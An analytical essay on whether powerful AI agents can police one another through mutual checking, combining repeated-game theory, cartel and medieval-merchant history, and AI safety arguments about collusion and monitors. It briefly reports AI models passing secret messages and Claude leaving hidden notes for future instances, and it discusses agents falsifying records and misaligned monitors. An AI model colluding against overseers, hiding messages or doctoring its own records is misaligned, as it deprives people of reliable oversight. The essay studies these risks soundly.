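# Shared records and mutual checking among powerful AI agents

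## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

In mutual checking, agents watch one another and penalise or block those that break agreed rules, with no single overseer above them. Merchants, cartels and nuclear powers have all tried versions of it. Some writers on artificial intelligence hope that it will also restrain powerful AI agents. These are systems that carry out long tasks on their own for different owners with different aims. Whether mutual checking can work for them depends partly on what they can find out about each other's conduct and on who keeps the record of it.

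In a simple example, five companies each have an AI agent, named A to E, that rents computers for them. The agents agree that none will rent more than 100 computers in a day, and that if one does, the others will refuse to trade with it for a month. One day E rents 160 computers, with 60 from A's company, 50 from B's and 50 from C's. D has no dealings with E that day. When the others ask, E hands over its own log, which lists 60 computers from A's company, 35 from B's and none from C's, for a total of 95.

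A compares the log with its own books, finds that its 60 machines match, and has no reason to doubt the rest. D can't check anything. B knows it supplied 50 machines, not the 35 in the log, so it can add A's 60 and work out that E took at least 110. C knows that the log leaves out 50 machines and arrives at 145. So two of the four checkers know that E broke the rule, though their totals differ and both are wrong. Neither can prove anything to A and D, who have only a competitor's word against E's log, and B doesn't know what C saw. B and C therefore wait. If B stopped trading with E, it would lose a month of business, hurt E only if most of the others joined in, and look to A and D as if it had broken off relations without cause.

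Suppose that every sale immediately goes onto a list that E cannot edit and that all five agents read. All four checkers see 160, and each knows that the others see it too, which removes the reason for waiting. Such a list is a shared record, meaning an account of who did what that every checker sees in the same version. It is also an uncontrolled record if no party whose conduct it describes can, acting alone, alter, delete, forge or withhold it. The record holder is the party that stores the record and decides who may read it. E was the record holder for the log in the example.

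### The hope and the doubt

In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), the science-fiction writer David Brin favors many separate AI entities that answer for what they do. He complains that people instead picture AI as the slave of a corporation, a blob that spreads everywhere or one all-powerful machine, and that each picture leads to disaster. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating, so he advises, "Sic them on each other." In WIRED he also proposed rewarding whistle-blowers with memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, a post on Brin's version of the idea, traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec's book of the same name. Brin adds a condition that directly concerns records, which is that each AI needs a lasting identity and an address in the real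 world, so that it can own up to its acts and others can denounce any entity that refuses to show ID.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, considers the narrower problem of how people could get honest answers from superintelligent question-answering systems that they do not trust. He made his argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He proposes that people have several different systems suggest answers and others find fault with those answers, under conditions that make conspiracy a losing strategy. The danger is collusion, which is cooperation among agents against the interests of those they should serve or check. On Drexler's account, collusion is harder when the actors are numerous and differ from each other, including in their aims, when their communication is restricted, when a few defectors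 can ruin a plot, and when the actors make one-off decisions and cannot observe each other's actions.

Part of that list is in tension with Brin's scheme. Observable actions help both conspiracies and honest enforcement, because a group can punish a member for breaking an agreement only if it can see which member did. A record that lets everyone see who exceeded the limit on machines could also let colluding agents see which of them had informed on the others. Drexler can keep his systems from learning about each other because he assumes that someone controls the information each receives, and in his design people choose among the plans. Nobody has that control over five agents with five owners. His argument gives good reason to think that collusion is avoidable, but it does not show that independently owned agents will police each other.

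Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect that AIs smart enough to matter will join forces. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a city of sociopaths nominally ruled by a few children. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, and the children pay informers from a chest of treasure. This works until the sociopaths can take the chest. Brin's rewards of memory and processing power play the same role as the treasure, so much of the disagreement is about whether anyone other than the AIs can control them once the AIs are strong. Yudkowsky and Soares argue mostly by analogy here, but they also point out that current models can already pass each other secret messages, even when trained separately.

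A companion page, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, adds that AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that other AIs can see they are trustworthy, or jointly oversee the building of a third AI they all trust. People lack the skill to take part in this. The AIs could then respect each other's property and ignore ours, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for collecting his hens' eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that AIs will enforce their rules perfectly well but that the rules will leave people out, whereas the agents in the example could not enforce their rule.

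Drexler replies to critics that it would take "something like a theorem" to dismiss the whole approach, and that deliberate diversity "can almost guarantee" that AIs fail to align with each other. His demand for an explicit argument seems fair, but his own claim about diversity is untested on systems as powerful as those both sides have in mind.

This dispute rests on a claim about records that has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that agents cannot keep one another in check at all without a shared record, meaning a common account of conduct that no one controls. The weak form is that they can, but that checking then takes more resources, breaks down more easily and works only under special conditions. One clear case of lasting mutual checking without a shared record would refute the strong form. Mind inspection, if AIs ever manage it, might be such a case, since an agent that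 can read another's intentions has less need to know the other's history. The weak form takes more work to test, because it requires comparing the resources checking took and how long it lasted with and without a record.

### Repeated games and what the players see

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a standard game theory model of agents that keep each other honest through the threat of future losses. In each round, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

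| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two self-interested players therefore end up with 1 each, although both would prefer the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

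If the game goes on, a player can lose later what it gains today. How much that matters depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next round relative to this one. Suppose each player cooperates until it sees a defection, then defects forever. Steady cooperation is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² and so on, which sums to 2/(1 − δ). A player that defects gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 and defecting 12. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 2.9 and defecting about 3.4, so the threat of permanent defection no longer deters. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, cite experiments in which language models cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but failed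 to cooperate in Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

The calculation assumes that every defection is discovered. Suppose instead that each is discovered with probability q, and that there are no false alarms. A player that defects once gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round if the other player finds out, so its expected loss is qδ/(1 − δ). Cooperation then holds only if q is at least (1 − δ)/δ. Patient players with δ = 0.9 need to catch one defection in nine. Players with δ = 0.6 need to catch two in three, so a player that can hide more than a third of its defections has no selfish reason to cooperate.

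Economists also distinguish between public and private monitoring. Under public monitoring, all players see the same signal of past conduct, whereas under private monitoring each player sees its own signal and does not know what the others saw. A public signal can be useful even when it is wrong. If it shows a defection that never happened, both players know that a punishment is starting, and they can end it together. Private errors are harder to handle. Suppose that both players cooperate, and that each independently misreads the other one time in ten. When a player sees an apparent defection, it must consider that, if it misread, there is a 90 per cent chance that the other player saw nothing wrong. Punishment will then look like an unprovoked attack and may start a feud, but ignoring such signals invites real defections. B and C had a similar problem, since each held good evidence but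 did not know what the others held. Private monitoring makes cooperation harder but not impossible. Economists have proved folk theorems, which state which outcomes sufficiently patient players can sustain, for private monitoring too.

### Records for AI agents

The groundwork for keeping records on AI agents is largely missing. Hadfield and Koh point out that trade among strangers relies on legal identity, such as the surnames that the Qin dynasty imposed for tax purposes or the registration that lets a firm sue and be sued. AI agents have no equivalent. Hadfield and Koh warn that without robust record-keeping, agents might be able to erase or falsify their records. These could include an agent's transcript, which is the stored sequence of its reasoning, its actions and the results returned to it. Agents may also influence their own memories. In safety tests, Anthropic's model Claude tried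 to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself when it anticipated a memory wipe.

Hadfield and Koh also report a theoretical result by the economist Harry Pei on communities whose members can manipulate their records. Cooperation always breaks down if the players are long-lived, but can sometimes survive if they are "medium-lived". In the simple game, by contrast, a longer future makes cooperation easier. Pei's result is worrying for AI, since an agent that runs for years and can copy its memory into a successor may be very long-lived. Even when records are honest, longer ones are not always better. Hadfield and Koh cite models in which erasing records helps some players, or stops business from concentrating on a few agents with long and favourable histories. They leave open whether one accidental breach of contract should put an agent on a permanent blacklist.

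Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, propose three measures: identifiers that show which agent took an action, real-time monitoring, and activity logs of an agent's inputs and outputs. The deployer, the company that runs the agent and serves it to users, can see all of that traffic. The provider of a tool, such as a booking site, sees only the requests that reach it. In the example, E's company is the deployer and A, B and C are in the position of tool providers, so the party with the most to hide sees everything and the independent parties each see only a part. Chan and colleagues suggest combining logs from several agents, and they note that some misconduct, such as collusion over prices, is visible only across a group. They also acknowledge that business customers ask for terms under which the deployer keeps no logs, that data protection law restricts what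 it may keep, and that anyone who runs a downloaded model on private hardware bypasses the deployer altogether.

A follow-up, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan, Wei and colleagues, including Hadfield, extends the list to shared systems outside the agents. Identity binding ties an agent to a person or company, which makes it harder for one party to pose as many. Certification attests to an agent's properties. Incident reports and rollbacks help after something has gone wrong. Commitment devices bind an agent to future conduct in a way others can verify beforehand. Some of these tools are useful to a single adopter. For example, a company that can undo its own agent's mistakes benefits at once. But agent IDs and shared records are useful only if other parties recognise them. Both papers offer designs and open questions but no trials.

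A good record still needs honest readers. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models a population of AI variants that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave people a share x of the resources, and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread when σq is smaller than x, because the expected penalty is then less than what they save by giving people nothing. If the monitors come from the AI population itself, the probability of detection falls to q₀(1 − z), where z is the misaligned share of the population and q₀ is the detection rate when every monitor is aligned. This creates a tipping point at z = 1 − x/(σq₀). For example, if x = 0.2, σ = 0.8 and q₀ = 0.5, the tipping point is one half. Misaligned variants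 die out below it and take over above it. Mohseni advises drawing monitors from outside the population they watch, but AIs that check only one another have no such monitors. A record that outsiders could reread might reduce the problem, but the model doesn't include one.

### Five questions for any record

Five questions let us compare merchants' ledgers, seismic sensors and AI transcripts, which have little in common on the surface. The strong and weak claims mainly concern the first two questions, but a bad answer to any of the others can make checking fail even where the record itself is sound.

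1. **Is the record the same for all?** B and C reached different totals from different evidence. A record holder can also cause such a split on purpose, by showing two readers two versions of one log.
2. **Can a checked party alter or withhold it?** E wrote the log, stored it and chose when to hand it over.
3. **Does it cover the conduct that matters?** A perfect list of rentals would miss any machines that E bought outright.
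4. **Can the checkers read it?** Privacy rules may keep them out. They may also have full access and fail to understand what they see, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI monitors would recognise every trick of the AIs they watch.
5. **Does anyone act on it?** Punishment cost B a month of trade. Yudkowsky and Soares put the same difficulty to anyone who plans to have AIs watch each other: "If you catch an AI cheating, what would you do then?"

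## Rival sellers who cannot see each other's prices

Economists have studied private monitoring mostly through cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. Where the law forbids such agreements, no court will enforce them, so the members must catch and punish cheats themselves. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, used this difficulty to explain why some cartels last and others collapse. Suppose a few sellers have settled on a price. A seller that secretly gives a discount takes customers from the others and earns more than it would at the agreed price. Each rival sees only its own sales, which also fall for innocent reasons, such as a customer closing a plant.

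A seller that loses business can't easily tell cheating from bad luck. As *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2016) explains, accusing a rival too soon may set off a costly price war, so the seller has to average its sales over many weeks. The more those sales normally vary, the longer it must wait, and the cheating rival keeps its profit during that time.

Stigler calculated how much business a cheat could take before a rival grew suspicious. In his model, a seller suspects a competitor once it has lost more customers than ordinary turnover would explain and that competitor has gained more than its share of them. With two sellers and 20 buyers, 95 per cent of whom normally stay with the same seller, a cheat can raise its sales by 6.9 per cent without arousing suspicion. With 400 buyers the limit is only 1.5 per cent, because luck averages out over many customers. If only 80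 per cent of buyers normally stay, the limit for 20 buyers rises to 12.6 per cent.

Gossip also helps sellers catch cheats, but mostly those who deal with many small buyers. If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about any one discount, it has a 63 per cent chance of hearing about at least one of 100 discounts, and is nearly certain to hear about at least one of 1,000. Stigler therefore expected cartel members to keep their prices up for small shops while secretly undercutting each other for large chains.

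Some cartels inspected their members' accounts, but Stigler thought this gave only limited assurance and that sellers ultimately had to get the true prices from buyers. But buyers invent offers to see whether a rival will match them, and they stop disclosing real discounts once they notice that disclosure makes the discounts disappear. A seller caught cheating can also blame a disobedient subordinate. The one buyer that reliably tells everyone what it was offered is a government that opens sealed bids in public and names each bidder and price. This system, which Stigler called the ideal instrument for detecting price-cutting, gives sellers a shared record that they don't control.

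### One signal or two

The payoffs from the previous section can be used to show how much depends on whether the sellers see the same evidence. A seller cooperates by keeping to the high price and defects by cutting it. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. The discount factor δ is 0.9, and each seller cooperates until it sees a bad signal, then defects for ever. Multiplying the discounted totals by 1 − δ turns them into averages per round, which are easy to compare with the payoffs in the table. Cooperating for ever is then worth 2 and defecting for ever is worth 1.

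Suppose first that both sellers read the same market report. If both kept to the price, it reads "good" 95 per cent of the time. If either of them cut it, it reads "bad" 95 per cent of the time. Let V be the value of following the rule. A seller gets 2 in this round, then faces a 95 per cent chance of continuing as before and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm that ends cooperation:

V = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 1), so V = 0.245/0.145 ≈ 1.69

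A seller that cuts its price once and then returns to the rule gets 3 now, but will probably trigger the punishment:

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.05V + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 1.23

Cutting the price doesn't pay, so sellers keep to the rule. The threat is also credible, because after a bad report each seller knows that the other will defect, and the best reply to a defector is to defect. Because of false alarms, sellers earn 1.69 rather than the 2 they would earn if the report never erred.

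Now give each seller its own signal about the other, still wrong 5 per cent of the time, and let the errors be independent. A false alarm may now reach one seller and not the other, so three values matter besides the 1 that each gets once both have switched to defection. Let W be the value to a seller when both are still cooperating, P its value when it has switched and its partner has not, and S its value when the partner has switched and it has not:

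P = 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.05P + 0.95 × 1), so P ≈ 1.21

S = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (0.05S + 0.95 × 1), so S ≈ 0.90

W = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.9025W + 0.0475P + 0.0475S + 0.0025 × 1), so W ≈ 1.56

In the last line, 0.9025 is the chance that both sellers see a good signal, 0.0475 is the chance that one particular seller gets a false alarm while the other doesn't, and 0.0025 is the chance that both get false alarms.

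Consider a seller that sees a bad signal after the first round. The rule tells everyone to begin by cooperating, so if its partner follows the rule, the signal must be an error. The partner's own signal was good with a probability of 95 per cent, in which case the partner intends to go on cooperating. The seller can ignore what it saw and stay with the rule, or punish:

Ignore: 0.95W + 0.05S ≈ 1.52

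Punish: 0.95P + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 1.20

A seller does better to ignore a bad signal after round one than to punish it. Its partner would reason the same way, so neither seller punishes. But then a price cut in round one has no consequences, so each seller makes one and the rule fails. Together the sellers have at least as much evidence as before, but neither knows any longer that the other saw the same thing.

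With these numbers, a seller should punish only if it thinks the chance that its partner is still cooperating is below about 23 per cent. A bad signal can't lower its estimate that far if it began the round certain that its partner would cooperate. If the partner instead started by cheating one time in seven, a bad signal would be believable and punishing would be worthwhile. A seller therefore needs some uncertainty about whether others will behave well for evidence of bad behaviour to affect its judgement.

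Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the mathematical difficulty of such games to this lack of common information. The example moves from fully common to fully separate signals, but a much smaller change can also disrupt coordination. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone. Sugaya and Takahashi (2013), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with private monitoring*, start with equilibria in which players coordinate on one public signal, then let their readings of it differ slightly. They prove that many of these equilibria are not robust to the change.

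### What can replace the common signal

Cooperation can survive a great deal of noise when the signal is public. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved a folk theorem for noisy public signals in 1994. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, explains that every kind of breach must affect the signal, and the effect must differ depending on who committed the breach. The market report in the example doesn't meet the second condition, because it reads "bad" whichever seller cut the price. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, explain why that matters. If the evidence points to one player, the group can shift profit from that player to the others, so a false alarm changes who gets the money without destroying any. Otherwise, the only available punishment harms everyone. The evidence can be weak, since sufficiently patient players respond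 even to a signal that is almost entirely noise.

Players who have only private signals can tell each other what they saw. In 1998 Compte, and separately Kandori and Matsushima, proved folk theorems for players who make public announcements. The announcements give everyone a common history on which to base punishments, although no one can verify them. To keep the reports honest, Kandori and Matsushima judge each player by what the others say, so that a player's own report has no effect on its own future payoff. This method requires that, for any two players, the signals of everyone else are good enough to show whether one of the two broke the agreement, and which. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024) point out in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* that players judged this way are indifferent between truth and lies. They look for a more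 robust arrangement, in which any lie that affects the outcome lowers the liar's payoff by at least a fixed amount, and find conditions under which a folk theorem still holds.

The five agents that rented computers to one another could have used such reports. If A, B and C had each announced how many machines they supplied to E, everyone could have added 60, 50 and 50 and found the breach without E's log. But the theorem depends on informants that have nothing to gain from lying. A competitor that wins E's customers during a month of exclusion would need some other reason to report the true number.

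Communication can make the difference between almost full cooperation and none. In *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), two players face the same payoffs as above, less 1 in each cell, so that full cooperation is worth 1 and permanent defection 0. Each receives occasional private signals whose frequency hardly depends on what the other does, 0.2 per unit of time if both cooperate and 0.21 if both defect. Neither can learn much from its own signals, but the two players' signals disagree ten times as often if someone is defecting. When the players can change their actions at short intervals but cannot communicate, the only equilibrium is permanent defection. If they can tell each other what they saw, they can reach a payoff of about 0.89. They have reason to be honest, because disagreement triggers punishment and a player is most likely to agree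 with a truthful partner if it reports what it saw.

Many real cartels similarly exchange sales figures that the members report themselves, and use them to check whether each has kept to its market share, according to Spector (2019) in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*. Spector shows that this can raise profits even if nobody can verify the figures until the true ones come out later. When market shares shift unexpectedly, the firms can immediately return business to the firm that lost share instead of fighting a price war. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information*, apply the theory to a more benign agreement, in which companies promise to tell each other about security breaches. In their model, a public rating of each company's candour can sustain the agreement. Without a rating body, a platform on which companies report their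 beliefs about one another can also sustain it.

### Cooperation without talk

Players can also cooperate without communicating, even when their signals are private. Ely and Välimäki showed this in 2002 for the two-player prisoner's dilemma with nearly perfect signals. Sugaya (2011), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, calls this approach "belief-free", meaning that each player's strategy remains optimal whatever the other has seen, so neither needs to guess what the other saw.

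A simple strategy of this type works in the example that defeated the permanent punishment. Each seller starts by cooperating and cooperates after every good signal. After a bad one it defects with probability r, for one round only. Cooperating costs a seller 1 now. It also raises the chance that the partner sees a good signal from 0.05 to 0.95, which makes the partner 0.9r more likely to cooperate in the next round, and a cooperating partner is worth 2. Cost and benefit are equal when

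1 = 0.9 × 0.9r × 2, which gives r ≈ 0.62

At this value, a seller earns the same whether it cooperates or defects, after any history, so it loses nothing by following the rule. Each seller earns about 1.94 per round, more than the 1.69 under permanent punishment with a common signal, mainly because a false alarm now interrupts cooperation for about a round instead of ending it permanently. The scheme works with error rates of up to about 22 per cent. Above that, even certain punishment in the next round is too weak to deter defection.

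So two sellers can deter each other from cheating almost perfectly without a shared record of what either did. But neither gains by punishing the other, and the arrangement depends on the discount factor being exactly 0.9. If both sellers are slightly more patient than that, each does better by always cooperating and never punishing, and a partner that notices this can cheat freely. If they are slightly less patient, each does better by always defecting.

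Cavounidis and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They ask which strategies remain optimal at all high discount factors, which matters if players know they are patient but not exactly how patient. With perfect monitoring, a version of the folk theorem still holds under this requirement. With private and independent signals, permanent defection is the only strategy that meets it in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. Belief-free strategies do have one advantage over those that rely on a public signal. Sugaya and Takahashi find that, under a condition on the signals, belief-free strategies are robust to small differences in what the players see.

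Ely and Välimäki's method gave a folk theorem only for the prisoner's dilemma. Hörner and Olszewski extended the result to other games in 2006, again with nearly perfect signals, by dividing play into long phases and making players indifferent only at the start of each. The question remained open for general private signals. Sugaya proved in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2022) that the theorem holds for nearly all two-player games if each player can receive enough different signals. The players need neither communication nor a public source of random numbers. The 2011 working paper version gives the result for any number of players.

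Sugaya's players communicate through their moves instead of talking. At the start of each phase, every player chooses between a generous strategy and a harsh one, and the choice determines how well one particular other player does. The players signal these choices to each other through their moves. They then play many rounds, gather statistical evidence about one another's play, and use further moves to report what they saw before the next phase begins. These messages can be garbled, and neither the sender nor the receiver can be certain that a message arrived intact. Much of the proof deals with what players should believe after such an error.

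Taken as a claim about all possible agents, the strong form of the claim about shared records is therefore false. Rational players can enforce an agreement without a common account of conduct, and Sugaya's theorem shows that this is true well beyond the prisoner's dilemma. The weak form fares much better, because the theorem makes heavy demands:

- **Patience.** For each outcome there is some discount factor above which players can sustain it, but that threshold may be extremely close to 1. This is why the theorem is consistent with the example in which cooperation was impossible without communication. There the players' patience was fixed, whereas Sugaya holds the signals fixed and lets patience rise.
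- **Known signals.** Players must know how likely every combination of signals is after every combination of moves. They also need a rich set of signals. In a two-player game with two moves each, the proof in the working paper requires at least six possible signals per player, and the sellers above had two.
- **Coordination.** The theorem states that a suitable set of strategies exists, and everyone must somehow arrive at the same one. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and a far simpler one. Wolitzky mentions a name for this gap in the theory, the "missing choreographer" problem.

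If a choreographer explained the strategies beforehand, the players would all know the rules, but they would not have a shared record of anyone's conduct. Each player's evidence would still be private.

Less patient players also need better evidence. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a limit on how strong players' incentives can be, given their patience, the precision of their signals and how much their payoffs vary. The limit applies to both public and private monitoring, so a shared record doesn't help if it is too vague for the players' level of patience. This problem is severe in large groups.

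### Larger groups

Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, give conditions under which repetition adds almost nothing to cooperation. They borrow a measure from data privacy that limits how much one person's conduct can alter what others observe. In its simplest form, the measure is a number γ, the most by which a single player can change the probability of any signal. Suppose that payoffs run from 0 to 1. The worst that can happen to a cheat is to fall from the best payoff to the worst in every later round, which is a loss of δ/(1 − δ). Cheating makes that fall more likely by at most γ. Players will therefore resist only those temptations that satisfy

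gain from cheating ≤ γ × δ/(1 − δ)

At δ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 9γ. In the sellers' game, cheating gains 1, which is a third of the payoff range of 3, so γ would have to be at least 1/27, or about 3.7 per cent. If there were 1,000 players, and inspectors checked a random selection of them each round and published what they found, they would have to check at least 38. Even that might not be enough, since the formula assumes the harshest possible punishment.

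Pai and colleagues apply their result to an industry in which each firm chooses how much to produce and all firms see the same market price. Random changes in demand also move the price, and with many firms, any one firm's effect is too small to distinguish from those changes. For any fixed level of patience, each firm then behaves almost as it would if the game were played only once. The price is a shared record that no single firm can edit, but it doesn't help the firms because they can't use it to identify who overproduced.

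Wolitzky's survey describes a more exact version of this condition, which he proved with Sugaya. The condition compares the bits of information received per player with the players' impatience, 1 − δ. A market price contains about as much information for 1,000 sellers as for ten, so the amount per seller shrinks as the group grows. A list with an entry for each seller grows with the group. Named entries also allow the guilty party alone to be punished. If a large group can only reward or punish everyone together, it needs a level of patience that Wolitzky considers implausible, because 1 − δ must shrink almost exponentially with the number of players.

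These results do not rule out large groups in which members watch their neighbours closely. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players in a network who see exactly what their neighbours do, but not what anyone else does, and can send their neighbours free messages. Benso proves that a folk theorem holds if removing any single player leaves the network connected. Renault and Tomala had already shown that it can fail otherwise.

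Suppose that agents A to E form a ring, so that E's neighbours are D and A. If E breaks the agreement, both neighbours see it and can tell C and B without going through E. Suppose instead that E is in the centre and each of the others is linked only to E. If D then breaks the agreement, E is the only witness. E can keep quiet or tell A that B did it, and A has no other source. E is now the record holder for the whole group and controls what the others learn, which no agent in the ring could do.

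Even in the ring, a player might falsely accuse a neighbour in the hope of profiting from its punishment. In Benso's protocol, players attach a fresh random number to every message. A player that catches a neighbour in a lie repeats the number attached to the lie, and players further away use these numbers to work out which messages to discard. Everyone eventually learns which player broke the agreement. The group then punishes that player, and afterwards rewards those who carried out the punishment.

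However, with five players in a ring, Benso's protocol needs two blocks of seven rounds each to spread the news reliably. At δ = 0.9, a punishment that begins 14 rounds late has only about 23 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. A public list would spread the news in one round. The proof also assumes that only one player misbehaves at a time. If A and C, B's only neighbours, worked together, they could tell B whatever they liked.

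Benso's network is closer than Sugaya's scheme to what real agents could run, because its members observe exact moves and pass on what they know. By the end of the protocol, they all hold the same account of the breach. The theorem shows that nobody needs to appoint a record holder, but the players still build a shared record before they act.

### When the cartel gets the record

Making conduct visible helps conspirators as well as honest enforcers. Stigler's sellers are conspiring against their customers, so a record that holds them to their agreement helps them overcharge.

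In Denmark, a few firms produced and sold ready-mixed concrete in each region. They gave customers secret discounts, and the competition authority took the secrecy as a sign that competition was weak. In 1993 it decided to collect and publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, report that average prices of those grades rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year of the first publication. They concluded that neither a business upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise. They thought it more likely that publication let the firms compete less fiercely.

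Albæk and colleagues add in the working-paper version that the authority regularly published the list prices and discounts of five to seven firms. Stigler's sellers lacked almost exactly this information. The authority, as an outside body, compiled it, named the firms, and showed it to all of them in the same form. A seller that gave a secret discount could now expect its rivals to read about it. A single episode can't rule out every other cause, but the change had the direction and size that the theory would predict.

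Overgaard and Møllgaard, two of the economists who studied the concrete market, note in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (2007) that the literature offers conflicting views on how openness affects a market. Better information can help firms plan, which also benefits buyers, but it can also help firms collude. A competition authority therefore has to consider who will use the information, and for what.

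Some cartels have deliberately hidden their members' individual figures from each other. Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky start from several such cases in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018) and show that a cartel can sometimes earn more when each firm's prices and sales stay private, because a firm can also use information about its rivals to work out when cheating would be most profitable.

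As an example with invented numbers, suppose that undercutting a rival gains a seller 1 in a quiet month and 5 in a busy one, that the two are equally likely, and that punishment costs 3.5. A seller that can see from its rival's figures that the month is busy will undercut, because 5 is more than 3.5. A seller that can't see those figures expects to gain 3 on average, which is less than the punishment, so it keeps to the cartel's agreement.

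This is consistent with the Danish case, where the discounts were themselves the cheating, so publishing them made it easier to catch. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, the same openness can also make cheating easier to plan, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. A record meant to support mutual checking should therefore show who broke a rule, but need not show everything about each member's current position.

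It also matters whether outsiders can read the record. Stigler thought the most efficient way to stop secret price cuts was to give each firm a fixed share of the market, inspect its output, and make firms that exceeded their share compensate the others. Legal cartels used this method widely, but illegal ones had to be more careful because the payments between firms and the output records would give the authorities the evidence they needed.

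## Merchants who rarely meet the same partner twice

Stigler's cartel members face the same rivals month after month. A merchant at a large medieval fair, by contrast, might buy cloth from a stranger and never see them again, so a victim of fraud had no later deal in which to retaliate. Other merchants had to punish the cheat, and they could do so only if they knew about the fraud. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) presents a model of how strangers might come to trust each other, inspired by the fairs of Champagne, the centre of European trade in the thirteenth century.

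Milgrom and colleagues treat each deal as a prisoner's dilemma. With 1 subtracted from every payoff in the earlier table, two honest traders earn 1 each, two cheats earn nothing, and a trader who cheats an honest partner earns 2 while the partner loses 1. They prove that if all traders knew how the others had behaved, patient traders would stay honest under any system of matching, because a cheat's next partner could punish the cheat on behalf of the last one. But if traders know only their own past deals, never meet anyone twice, and cannot influence their future partners even through a chain of other people, everyone cheats at every opportunity.

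### A judge with a list

Milgrom and colleagues restore honest trade by adding a judge, who has no power to seize goods or jail anyone. Each deal now has six steps:

1. Before trading, each trader can pay the judge a fee, Q, to learn whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
3. A victim can complain to the judge at a cost of C, but only after paying for the look-up in step 1.
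4. The judge investigates, without error, and awards damages of J if the complainant was honest and the partner cheated.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay. Paying costs f(J), which can be more than J because moving wealth over long distances is expensive.
6. If the cheat refuses, the judge adds the unpaid judgment to a permanent list.

Traders with clean records pay for the look-up and deal honestly with others who have done the same. They cheat anyone with an unpaid judgment, which Milgrom and colleagues say can also stand for refusing to trade. This behaviour is an equilibrium if three conditions hold, where α is the payoff from cheating an honest partner:

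- f(J) ≥ α − 1, so that the fine costs a cheat at least as much as cheating gained.
- J ≥ C, so that complaining is worth the victim's trouble.
- f(J) ≤ (1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ), so that paying the fine costs less than losing all future trade.

Suppose that α = 2, a look-up costs 0.2, a complaint costs 0.3, half of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim, and δ is 0.9. The judge sets damages at 1, so a cheat must pay 2 for the victim to receive 1. The cheat gains 1 from cheating and then pays 2, so he loses more than he gains. The victim spends 0.3 on the complaint to recover 1. Honest trade is worth 0.8 per deal after the look-up fee, so a cheat who refuses to pay damages saves 2 but loses future trade worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2.

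A harsher judge could make this system fail. If damages were 4, a cheat would have to give up 8 and would rather leave for good. Victims would foresee this and stop complaining. Since the judge learns of fraud only from complaints, he would then have no fraud to record.

The rule in step 3 gives traders a selfish reason to check their partners. A trader who skips the look-up can't complain afterwards, so the partner will cheat. The list is very short. It contains no history of deals, and a trader who once cheated and paid up looks the same as one who never cheated. While everyone follows the rules, there are no complaints or fines, and the only running cost is the fee.

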